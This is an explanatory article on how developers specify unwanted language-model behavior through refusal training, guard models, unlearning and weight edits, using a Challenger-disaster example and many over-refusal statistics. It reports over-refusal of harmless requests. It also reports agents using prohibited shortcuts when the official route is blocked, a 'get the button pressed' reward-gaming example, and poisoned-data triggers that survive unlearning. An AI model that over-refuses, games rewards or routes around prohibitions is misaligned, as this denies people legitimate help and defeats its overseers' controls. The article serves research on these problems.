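# Specifying unwanted AI behavior by example prompts or by underlying capability

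## Specifying unwanted behavior by name, by example and by capability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce output that their developers don't want, such as help with weapons, a private person's medical history or pages of a copyrighted novel. To prevent this, a developer first has to specify the target, which is the behavior, knowledge or skill that the model should not show. Developers describe targets in quite different ways.

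To see the differences in a harmless case, suppose a developer wants a model to stop revealing facts about the Challenger disaster. On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died. The case comes from SUITE, a set of test questions that Peleg, Singh and colleagues built to study how models forget (*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, 2026).

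The developer could give a name, such as "Challenger", and target every question that contains it. They could list questions that the model should not answer. Or they could specify that no user should be able to learn the facts of the disaster from the model, however they ask. Exemplar specification means giving a name, example prompts or example documents, while capability specification means describing what a user could learn or accomplish.

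The descriptions give the same result for the most obvious question, but different results when a user asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without mentioning the shuttle, or about Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean.

| Question | Contains the name? | On the developer's list? | Gives away a fact about the disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long after liftoff did Challenger break apart? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
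| How far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen? | No | No | Yes |
| In what year did Challenger first fly? | Yes | No | No |
| How deep is Challenger Deep? | Yes | No | No |

The developer cares about the last column, but it takes some work to fill in. For example, cold weather contributed to the failure of a rubber seal on one of the shuttle's boosters, so someone has to decide whether the model should still explain to an engineering student why cold rubber seals badly. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", raises the same difficulty about a request to forget Stephen King, which might mean the novelist's life, the books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. To specify a capability, the developer has to settle these questions, which a name leaves open.

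### How a description becomes a change in the model

Four families of methods turn a description into a change in what the model does, and they have some parts in common. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the text it should have produced. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so if the model gives "73" a probability of 0.9 at the right place in a sentence about Challenger, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to lower the loss. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training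 on examples a developer has picked for some purpose. Between the input and the output, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which change from layer to layer.

Refusal training is fine-tuning on example requests so that the model declines them and others like them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write its loss as a sum of two terms:

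$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

The first term pairs harmful requests $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, and the second pairs harmless requests $x_b$ with helpful answers $y_a$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. In the Challenger case, the developer's list of questions would supply the harmful requests in the first term, so the target would be described only by requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, criticize refusal training for this focus on requests. They argue that it makes safety a yes-or-no decision about the user's apparent intent, with too little attention to what an unsafe answer would contain.

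A guard model leaves the main model alone. It is a separate classifier that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed, and the surrounding software blocks whatever gets the wrong label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way of building one. People write a policy, collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under the policy, and train the classifier on the labels. The classifier never gets the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the examples with each label have in common, so its description of the target is a pile of labelled texts. (Newer guard models read a written policy each time they judge something.)

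Unlearning, as most researchers use the word, is any later change to a trained model that is meant to remove knowledge or behavior. Yoon and colleagues would keep the term for a stricter goal, a model that is indistinguishable from one that never trained on certain listed data. The developer supplies a forget set $D_f$, which shows the method what to remove, and a retain set $D_r$, which shows it what to keep. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general form:

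$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}[\ell_{adv}(x;\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}[\ell_{reg}(x;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The second term is an ordinary loss that preserves performance on the retain set. The first worsens performance on the forget set, and methods differ mostly in how they do that. Gradient ascent reverses normal training, making "73" less probable after a sentence about Challenger. Other methods train the model to reply that it does not know, or scramble its activations on forget-set text. Every method targets whatever the forget set shows, and Zhu and colleagues note that the set only "approximates" the domain. The retain set matters nearly as much, because it limits what the method removes. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) treats choosing the forget set as part of the unlearning problem. In its experiments, the same forget set caused different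 collateral damage under different algorithms.

Weight edits change a stored association directly, without a long round of training. The common approach, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, set out, treats one weight matrix $W$ inside a layer as a lookup table. An activation goes in as a key $k$, and a value $v$ comes out that helps determine the answer. For a sentence such as "The president of the United States is", the editor reads the key from the activation at "States", the last token of the subject's name. The editor then searches for a value that would make the model give the desired new answer, and computes a change $\Delta$ that solves

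$$\min_\Delta \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W+\Delta)k = v$$

where $K_0$ and $V_0$ are keys and values that should stay as they were. To edit away the 73 seconds, a developer would take the key at the end of the word "Challenger" and attach a different answer to it. The description of the target is a name in a sentence, together with a replacement for what used to follow.

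In these standard forms, none of the four takes the capability specification as input. A developer may have it in mind while writing the examples, but the training program receives only the examples.

### Covering too little and covering too much

A description can fail by covering too little or too much. If it covers too little, the target remains. In unlearning, Peleg and colleagues call this under-forgetting, where a supposedly removed fact comes back when someone rewords the question. With refusal training and guard models, the corresponding error is missed harm, which researchers usually report as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

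A description that covers too much can damage knowledge and behavior that should have been kept. Over-forgetting is the loss of knowledge outside the target because it resembles the examples, as when a model made to forget the Challenger disaster can no longer give the year of the shuttle's first flight. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Xue and colleagues attribute some over-refusal to harmless wording in the training examples. If many harmful requests contain "Can you help me", the model may learn to associate that phrase with refusing.

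Developers sometimes accept the second error on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company first gave Claude Fable 5 a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to delay general access during research on a finer one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

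Measuring only one of the errors can make a model look much better than it is. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on harmful requests in up to 60 languages, and on harmless versions that kept the sentence structure but used innocent words. On one of their two test sets, GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 32% of the harmless versions. Olmo-3.1-32B refused fewer than 5% of the harmless versions but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated harmful requests. Qwen3.5-27B did well on both counts (0.4% and 3.5%), though it refused 17% of the harmless versions on the other test set. The refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. They often disagreed because a softened request still seemed harmful to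 them.

For a fixed description, stricter settings generally produce more of one error and less of the other. But a poor description can produce both at once. A filter on the word "Challenger" lets the question about January 1986 through and blocks the one about the ocean floor, and making the filter stricter or looser fixes neither error.

The two sides also differ in size. The facts to remove make up a short list, though each can be phrased in endless ways. The model should keep everything else it knows, and Peleg and colleagues point out that nobody can write all of that down.

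### Three ways to vary a request

There are at least three kinds of request for a target that is not on the list, and a safeguard can stop one kind but not another.

A paraphrase keeps the subject explicit but changes the wording, language or format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the example of Stephen King's year of birth, 1947. A developer can train a model not to answer a direct question about when King was born, but the model may still complete a sentence with the year or pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test. It can still pick the letter because the training made "1947" less probable without changing the probability of "A", the correct choice.

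An indirect question, also called a circumlocution, describes its subject without naming it, as in "the disaster of January 1986". To answer, the model has to identify the event and then recall the fact. A word filter that catches most English paraphrases of the Challenger question would find no match here, although a guard model that checks answers might still detect "73 seconds" in the answer.

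A compositional request is a request, or a series of them, in which the developer would permit each part but not the combined result. For example, a user asks when Challenger last flew, and in another conversation asks when the astronaut Judith Resnik died. The first is a question about the spacecraft's history and the second is ordinary biography. Both answers are January 28, 1986, so the user can infer that Resnik died on that flight. A guard model that checks answers one at a time would find nothing to block, because neither answer contains that fact.

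The border between the last two is not sharp. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes test questions that require the model to connect several facts. Some refer to a subject by an alias, which makes them indirect questions in the sense above. Others chain facts together, such as "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" The removed fact is that he was a citizen of France. Neither the question nor the answer, Europe, mentions France, but the model has to use the removed fact to reach the answer. Here the model combines the facts within a single answer, whereas in the Resnik case the user combines them afterwards.

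### Why developers use examples anyway

The most basic reason developers use examples despite these drawbacks is that training needs them. A loss compares the model's probabilities with particular text, so a person or program must first turn a requirement such as "no user should learn the facts of the disaster" into specific cases. Examples are also easy to check. A developer can run the list again after training and count the unwanted answers, but there is no such simple test for a claim about every possible way of asking.

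Sets of examples have also become cheap to produce. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a field, had it write 4,000 short textbook chapters, and kept the 20,000 longest sentences as a forget set. With one unlearning method, this set lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on a biosecurity test from 67.5% to 30.9%, the same result as a set assembled by experts. The generated set was less effective on Llama3-8B, where the same method lowered accuracy from 71% to 49%, compared with 28% for the experts' set. For guard models, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform its own model that reads a written policy and reasons about it. The classifiers also run faster and cost less.

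Models generalize from examples, often far beyond them. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on refusals and helpful answers in many languages, and safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. Such training can also make models refuse harmless prompts. In the smaller Olmo-3-7B, the first stage cut unsafe answers on one held-out test from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised refusals of the prompts' harmless counterparts from 2.7% to 28.4%. A second stage, which trained the model on preferences between its own answers, reduced those refusals only to 19.8%.

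## Why a set of examples does not determine the target

A list of examples doesn't specify how far a method should go beyond it. A developer who supplies 50 documents about the Challenger disaster may want data deletion, where the model behaves as if it had never trained on those 50, or concept removal, where it behaves as if it had never trained on any document about the disaster. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define both goals and argue that researchers have confused them by calling both "unlearning".

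### Two definitions of success

Let $D$ be the training data and $A$ the training procedure, so that $A(D)$ is the trained model. The forget set $S$ is the part of $D$ that a developer wants to delete. The developer could retrain from scratch on the remaining data, $D \setminus S$, but this usually costs too much for a large model. An unlearning method $U$ instead starts from $A(D)$ and is meant to produce a similar result at lower cost.

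Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. The definition of data deletion therefore compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible weights, it requires

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

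Here $R$ can stand for any property of a model, such as answering "73 seconds" when someone asks how long after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how much mismatch is allowed. If both are zero, the unlearned models and the retrained models must have exactly the same distribution. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is zero, and 80% of retrained models answer "73 seconds". Then between about 78% and 82% of unlearned models must give that answer. These limits come from applying the inequalities both to the models that give the answer and to those that don't. So data deletion can require a model to keep answering questions about the documents on the list.

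For concept removal, let $S^{\text{full}}$ be the complete set of examples in $D$ that show the unwanted behavior or concept, of which $S$ is a representative part. The goal is

$$U(A(D),S,D) \approx A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

where $\approx$ means that the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and leave open how to measure the closeness. The method still receives only $S$, but its success now depends on $S^{\text{full}}$, so it has to work out the rest for itself. If the developer has managed to list every example, the two goals coincide.

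### Why deleting the examples may change nothing

How much difference a single example makes depends on two quantities. The memorization score, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020, measures an example's effect on the model's answer to that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the example, $y_i$ is its label in the training data, and $f$ is a model from a random training run. The score is the chance that the model outputs $y_i$ after training on all the data, minus the chance after training on everything except that example. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a high score, because a model would be unlikely to call the cat a chair without training on that photograph. A correctly labelled cat usually has a low score, because the model can learn to recognize it from other cat photographs.

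Cross-influence measures the effect of example $i$ on the answer to some other example $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(i,j) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j]$$

If the examples in $S$ have little influence on themselves or on other examples, deleting them leaves the model unchanged. If they mostly influence themselves, deleting them makes the model fail only on those examples. If they strongly influence both themselves and others, deleting them also damages the model's answers to other examples.

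In the Challenger case, suppose that 1,000 training documents state that the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and that the developer lists 50 of them. Both document counts are invented.

| Documents left that state the 73 seconds | Chance that the model answers correctly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% |
| 999 | 98% |
| 950 (without the listed 50) | 98% |
| 0 | 4% |

Each document has a memorization score of zero for this fact, because leaving out that document alone changes nothing. For data deletion, the reference is the model trained on 950 of the documents, so the original model needs no change for this fact. For concept removal, the reference is the model trained on none of them, so the chance of a correct answer has to fall from 98% to 4%, a joint effect that the single-document scores do not show.

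Now suppose that only one document in the training data names the café where a reporter watched the launch, and that this document is on the list. A model trained on it names the café 30% of the time, and a model trained without it never does. Data deletion would then remove the café's name but leave the 73 seconds. In general, it removes what is found only in the listed documents, whereas the developer presumably chose them for what they have in common.

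Differentially private training puts a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect a model, so the model may already satisfy the definition of data deletion for one document without any change. The guarantee weakens for longer lists, because the standard bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of deleted examples. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 50 documents, the bound is 5, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 148. Concept removal would still require a large change to such a model.

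Retraining experiments show the same effect with real text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete word for word from the first, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the removed passages. The researchers searched the training data for near-copies of a few of these and found some every time. They then applied a much stricter filter, which cut any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a removed passage. Models trained on the remaining text still completed about 1% of the passages, many of which were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

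These models are small by current standards, though the surviving share was fairly stable across the sizes tested. The result matters for unlearning because data deletion methods try to match a model retrained from scratch, and a method that did so perfectly would leave the same 40% in place.

### Many behaviors fit the same examples

Concept removal seems closer to what a safety developer wants, but the examples alone don't determine which concept to remove. The 50 documents all mention the 73 seconds, but they are also all about the Challenger disaster, the Space Shuttle program and American accidents, and perhaps all are news articles in English. Each of these descriptions has its own $S^{\text{full}}$ and therefore its own reference model. $S^{\text{full}}$ could be as narrow as $S$ itself, which turns the goal back into data deletion, or as wide as all of $D$, in which case the reference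 model would have learned nothing.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete $S$ doesn't pick out one behavior. Even if the developer knew that all of $S^{\text{full}}$ was among the 1,000 documents, $2^{950}$ different subsets of them would include the 50 on the list. Nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary and match no concept, so an unlearning method has to favor natural ones, as any learning method does when it generalizes. A retain set narrows the choice by showing what to keep, but it is also only a list of examples.

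In practice, much of this preference comes from the unlearning algorithm. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* tested requests to stop models from reproducing 50 songs and books. The researchers used keyword search to find related text in a training corpus, and ran several algorithms on the same forget sets. On average over three models, the number of passages a model could reproduce from the requested works fell by 10.5% with one algorithm, 32.8% with another and 98.2% with a third. The third algorithm also removed 83.5% of the reproducible passages from works nobody had asked to remove.

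Finding more of $S^{\text{full}}$ is hard too, because the relevant text is scattered. In one corpus, pieces of the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents. Elsewhere online, the lyrics appeared in a Python file and in a restaurant review that used the chorus to praise a sandwich. Some of the text can even be older than the work itself, as with a song by The Weeknd that quotes a poem from 1910. To test the best possible list, the researchers gave one algorithm every passage they would later use to check the requested works. The number of reproducible passages from those works fell by 99%, but the number from other works also fell by 86%, so better coverage of the target did not limit the algorithm's effect to the target.

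Unlearning from examples can remove less or more than the developer intended. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for data deletion failed badly when the researchers could identify only part of the corruption. They also cite a model that had unlearned instructions for theft and became less willing or able to explain bomb-making, which wasn't in the forget set. They interpret this as removal of a general tendency to give harmful answers. A developer might want that broader effect, but the theft examples alone don't specify it.

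The definition of concept removal also assumes that $S^{\text{full}}$ exists. This is roughly true for facts about one event, but according to the paper, a general skill may have no natural set of this kind. The paper's example is edge detection, an image model's ability to find the outlines of objects. Almost any photograph can contribute to that skill, so there is no obvious group of photographs to leave out, and removing the skill may require a different definition. Persuasive writing is probably closer to edge detection than to knowledge of the Challenger disaster in this respect.

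A forget set may also contain nothing that the model trained on. Outside researchers often can't see a model's training data, and Zhu and colleagues generated new textbook sentences for their forget sets. Strict data deletion of such a set would require no change to the model, yet unlearning with those sentences sharply lowered one model's biosecurity score. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest widening their definition of concept removal to allow for forget sets from outside the training data.

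### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Triantafillou and colleagues would call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for concept removal. They argue that learning means generalizing beyond the training examples, so reversing it should generalize too. Yoon and colleagues instead reserve "unlearning" for data deletion and say other work should go by names such as suppression, editing or alignment. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the broad term but divides it into removal, which concerns the influence of training data, and suppression, which concerns what the model outputs.

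The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it is also about what the target is. Triantafillou and colleagues hold that the target corresponds to a set of training examples, even if nobody can list them all. Yoon and colleagues argue that a safety target is a policy about what the model should and shouldn't do, and that no set of training examples can determine that policy. For example, someone who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France has to decide whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. A structured map of facts and their connections doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide how many connections to follow.

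Yoon and colleagues seem right about this for capability specifications. In the earlier case of the astronaut Judith Resnik, a model that never trained on an account of the disaster might still have trained on a table of shuttle flights and a short biography with her date of death. If those don't count as documents about the disaster, concept removal permits the model to combine them, infer that she died on the flight, and tell a user. A developer who wants no user to learn this from the model would count that as a failure. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about Spiderman. Even if a company removed every copyrighted picture of him from the training data, the model might still produce images that resemble him, because models generalize beyond their training data.

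Training on a set of examples can also affect a model's behavior far beyond those examples. Yoon and colleagues use the term derived capability for a skill that a model gained at least partly from the forget set and that extends beyond it. Their main case is a company that trains a model on another model's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to delete that data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 70% of new mathematics problems and that a model retrained without the data solves 55%. Correct data deletion should lower the first model's accuracy to 55%. If it refuses every problem in the deleted data but still solves 70% of new ones, it still benefits from that data. Data deletion is therefore not always the smaller task, and it can require removing a skill that the developer would like to keep.

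Poisoned data is a similar case. An attacker plants it to make a model misbehave when it meets some trigger, and whether the model can repeat the planted text doesn't matter to the attacker. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove this behavior, even though the forget set consisted of the poisoned examples.

Yoon and colleagues judge unlearning against a retrained model. One objection is that many applications only need the model not to answer. They reply that a model that doesn't give an answer under one set of questions can give it under another, and that it can keep a derived capability even when it doesn't answer. That is a good reason to test more widely, but it doesn't show that a retrained model is the right standard for safety, as they concede when they discuss duplicates. If the same information appears in documents that the developer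 may keep, a retrained model can answer from those, and a correctly unlearned model should too. If the developer still wants the model not to answer, Yoon and colleagues classify the goal as policy design, which keeps their definition consistent but excludes most safety work.

The objection that retraining a large model takes too much compute is easier to answer. A definition can describe a goal that takes a lot of compute to check, and a researcher can state which less demanding substitute they used. The difficulty is more serious for concept removal, because the researcher would also have to find $S^{\text{full}}$ before retraining without it.

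Another proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each qualifier comes with a definite standard of success. Triantafillou and colleagues object that such names don't make clear whether they describe the method's input or its result, since deleting the same kind of data might remove a whole concept or nothing at all. They also reject letting each paper state its own setting, arguing that shared definitions make results easier to compare.

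The choice of word matters much less once a paper states which model the method should match, because that determines which tests are relevant. For example, a membership inference attack tests whether a particular text was in the training data. If the attack fails on all 50 listed documents, this is some evidence for data deletion but almost none for concept removal, because the model may still retain everything in the other 950.

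### The nearest unblocked strategy

The worry that a list of prohibitions leaves gaps is older than research on unlearning in language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described the problem for AI agents in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital. An agent tries to maximize a score, its utility function $U_i$, and its best available plan is $X_i$. The developers dislike that plan, so they add a penalty $P_i$, giving a new utility function $U_{i+1}$. The agent may behave well at first. But the penalty hasn't changed the reason $X_i$ scored highly, and when the agent becomes able to consider more options, its new best plan may be a close variant of $X_i$ that the penalty doesn't cover.

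In Yudkowsky's story, developers tell an agent to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They penalize that, and later it turns to cocaine, then to research on a new drug that isn't on any list, then to paying people to administer the drugs. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a milder example in which a cleaning robot rushes and knocks over a white vase. Suppose the robot's fastest route takes 60 seconds and breaks the white vase, another takes 61 seconds and breaks a blue one, and a careful route takes 90 seconds (the times are invented). A ban on breaking white vases would make the robot switch to the 61-second route and break the blue vase instead.

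The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the agent chooses actions for their results, or runs some other search that keeps applying the same criterion after an option is blocked. Second, it has too many options for anyone to check them all. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can examine every square and confirm that no other square works like the center, but nobody can do this for drugs or ways of persuading people. Third, the designers cannot state exactly what they value. Chess is also too complicated to check in full, but the designers of a chess program can define a win exactly, so they don't need an endless series of patches.

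Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that a system that maximizes an explicit goal with a few ad hoc exceptions looks unworkable for many reasons, and that sensible people probably wouldn't build one. Yudkowsky still expected advanced agents to end up maximizing something over a large range of options, but agreed to state that assumption more clearly. Some current agents do seem to look for other ways to finish a task when one is blocked. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) blocked the official way to finish a task, and the use of shortcuts that the instructions prohibited rose by 15.7 percentage points.

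In an older case, Douglas Lenat's search program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game and found a powerful way to swap damaged ships for fresh ones held in reserve. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and later years to weaken this tactic. According to a comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, which draws on Lenat's own description, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

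A model that merely generalizes narrowly does not search for the gaps left by its training examples. If it no longer states Stephen King's year of birth but still picks it in a multiple-choice test, it reveals the year only when a user happens to ask in that form. Suppose that the training examples protect against all but one in a thousand ways of asking. Ordinary users would rarely find the exception, whereas an agent whose best remaining plan relied on it would use it every time it noticed it. However, a user who rewords a request until something works does the searching that the model does not, so the two failures can look much the same when the user is determined.

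More examples can help with narrow generalization, because each one can cover further cases that resemble it. With a searching agent, a new prohibition may only shift the best plan to a similar one that isn't prohibited. Arbital recommends allowing a limited set of approved strategies instead of prohibiting an ever longer list of bad ones. The LessWrong post suggests combining the two problems by treating prohibitions as training examples. An agent that has learned not to break white, blue or red vases could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. This works if the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits, as a rule about all vases probably is. But a commenter on the post describes a case where it isn't. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, the rule "get the button pressed" fits every example and may be simpler than any rule about what the people wanted.

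## What refusal training learns from example requests

In refusal training, too, several rules can fit the same examples. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Such a data set doesn't label which part of a harmful request is the reason for refusing it, so the model may learn to refuse because of the topic, a particular phrase or the kind of help the user wants.

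### From pairs to refusals

In the simplest form of refusal training, each step makes a prepared refusal, such as "I'm sorry", more probable given the activations that a harmful request produces. This also makes the model more likely to refuse other requests that produce similar activations, so it can refuse requests that weren't in the training data.

Once the probability reaches 0.99, the loss is only 0.01 and the example hardly changes the weights. By then the model refuses the training requests, though not necessarily for the developer's reason. Using the same refusal for every request may make this worse, because the model can lower its loss just by learning when to produce one stock sentence. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on reasons for refusing, without the stock sentence, answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

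Xue and colleagues also tested two variants. One inserts the first words of a compliant answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply. The other uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answer $y$ to a request $x$, a program assigns a reward $r(x,y)$, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

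Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training requests and the model's own answers to them. The fraction divides an answer's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, by its probability under a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of its logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Xue and colleagues computed the reward with a rule that checks whether the answer is harmful. Developers can also use a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Either way, the reward depends on the model's answer as well as the request. But the average covers only the training requests, so training doesn't directly score answers to requests unlike them.

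### Features that accompany harmful requests

A toy example shows how a harmless feature can come to trigger refusal. Suppose a model detects only whether a request asks for something harmful and whether it contains "Can you help me". In the training data, every harmful request has both features and every harmless request has neither. Because the features always occur together, each training step changes their weights by the same amount. Suppose training ends with each feature adding 4 points to a starting score of −4, and a score of $s$ gives a refusal probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

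| Request | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the phrase | 4 | 98% |
| Harmless, without the phrase | −4 | 2% |
| Harmless, with the phrase | 0 | 50% |
| Harmful, without the phrase | 0 | 50% |

The model does well on the kinds of request it trained on but makes both errors on other kinds. Adding harmless requests that contain the phrase would help with both, because training would then have to make the model rely less on the phrase and more on the harm.

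A language model has far more features, but Xue and colleagues found a similar effect. They call the harmless parts of harmful training requests "refusal triggers". To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request and rewrite the request to keep those events but drop the harmful purpose. For example, a request about stealing documents became a question about how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version, and tried again if it would not.

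GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The table shows refusal rates for a version of Llama 3 that initially refused few requests. The training put a fifth of the weight on refusals and the rest on harmless requests.

| Version of the harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
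| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Changing only the wording made almost no difference, but removing content did. The model had apparently learned to associate refusal with the situations described in the harmful requests, rather than memorizing particular phrases. In a separate test on Llama 2, activations for harmless requests were also closer to those for the triggers when the model refused than when it answered.

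To reduce needless refusals, Xue and colleagues propose using the triggers to write the harmless requests in the training data. They replaced about 22,000 general instructions with 248 of these requests. The Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics problems when trained with the general instructions, but only 1.0% when trained with the trigger-based requests. On a set of ordinary user requests, refusals fell from 57.2% to 21.1%. The model also became somewhat less safe. The attack success rate on one test of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it had been 85.7% before any refusal training.

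Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level of the untreated model, but their table shows otherwise for Llama 3, which still refused more often than its untreated version on all five harmless tests (for example, 21.1% against 5% on the ordinary requests). They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify an answer that apologizes and then helps. The improvement over general instructions is probably too large for such errors to explain.

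### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal and missed harm on prompts that resemble each other. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 250 safe prompts that appear unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts that share their templates. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program has the same form as a question about how to kill a person. A model that reacts only to the verb will treat the two alike, so it will do badly on either the safe prompts or the unsafe ones.

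*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. If models differed only in how strict they were, this correlation should be negative. The study covered 21 open-weight models, most of them a few generations old. On the OR-Bench test, Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

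Some of the over-refusal was linked to words for groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. This is likely because such words are common in the hateful requests that developers train models to refuse.

Barmina and colleagues' own experiment shows that refusal training can have uneven effects. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 7,000 requests in five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. The training answers came from 14 handwritten refusals, which offered support and pointed the user to professional help.

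| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Refused unsafe prompts in XSTest | 59.0% | 17.0% |
| Refused safe prompts in XSTest | 13.2% | 3.6% |

The fine-tuned model looked perfectly safe on SORRY-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harmful request, but it refused far fewer of the unsafe prompts in XSTest than it had before fine-tuning. It also refused fewer safe prompts, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

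Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training worked within its five areas and generalized poorly beyond them. This can't be the whole explanation, because SORRY-Bench also extends well beyond those areas. The model may also have learned to recognize the style of prompts in safety data sets. The training requests came from such data sets, and the researchers excluded 37 SORRY-Bench prompts that also appeared in the training data. The two tests also used different automatic judges, which may explain part of the contrast. Whatever the explanation, the SORRY-Bench result alone would have been very misleading.

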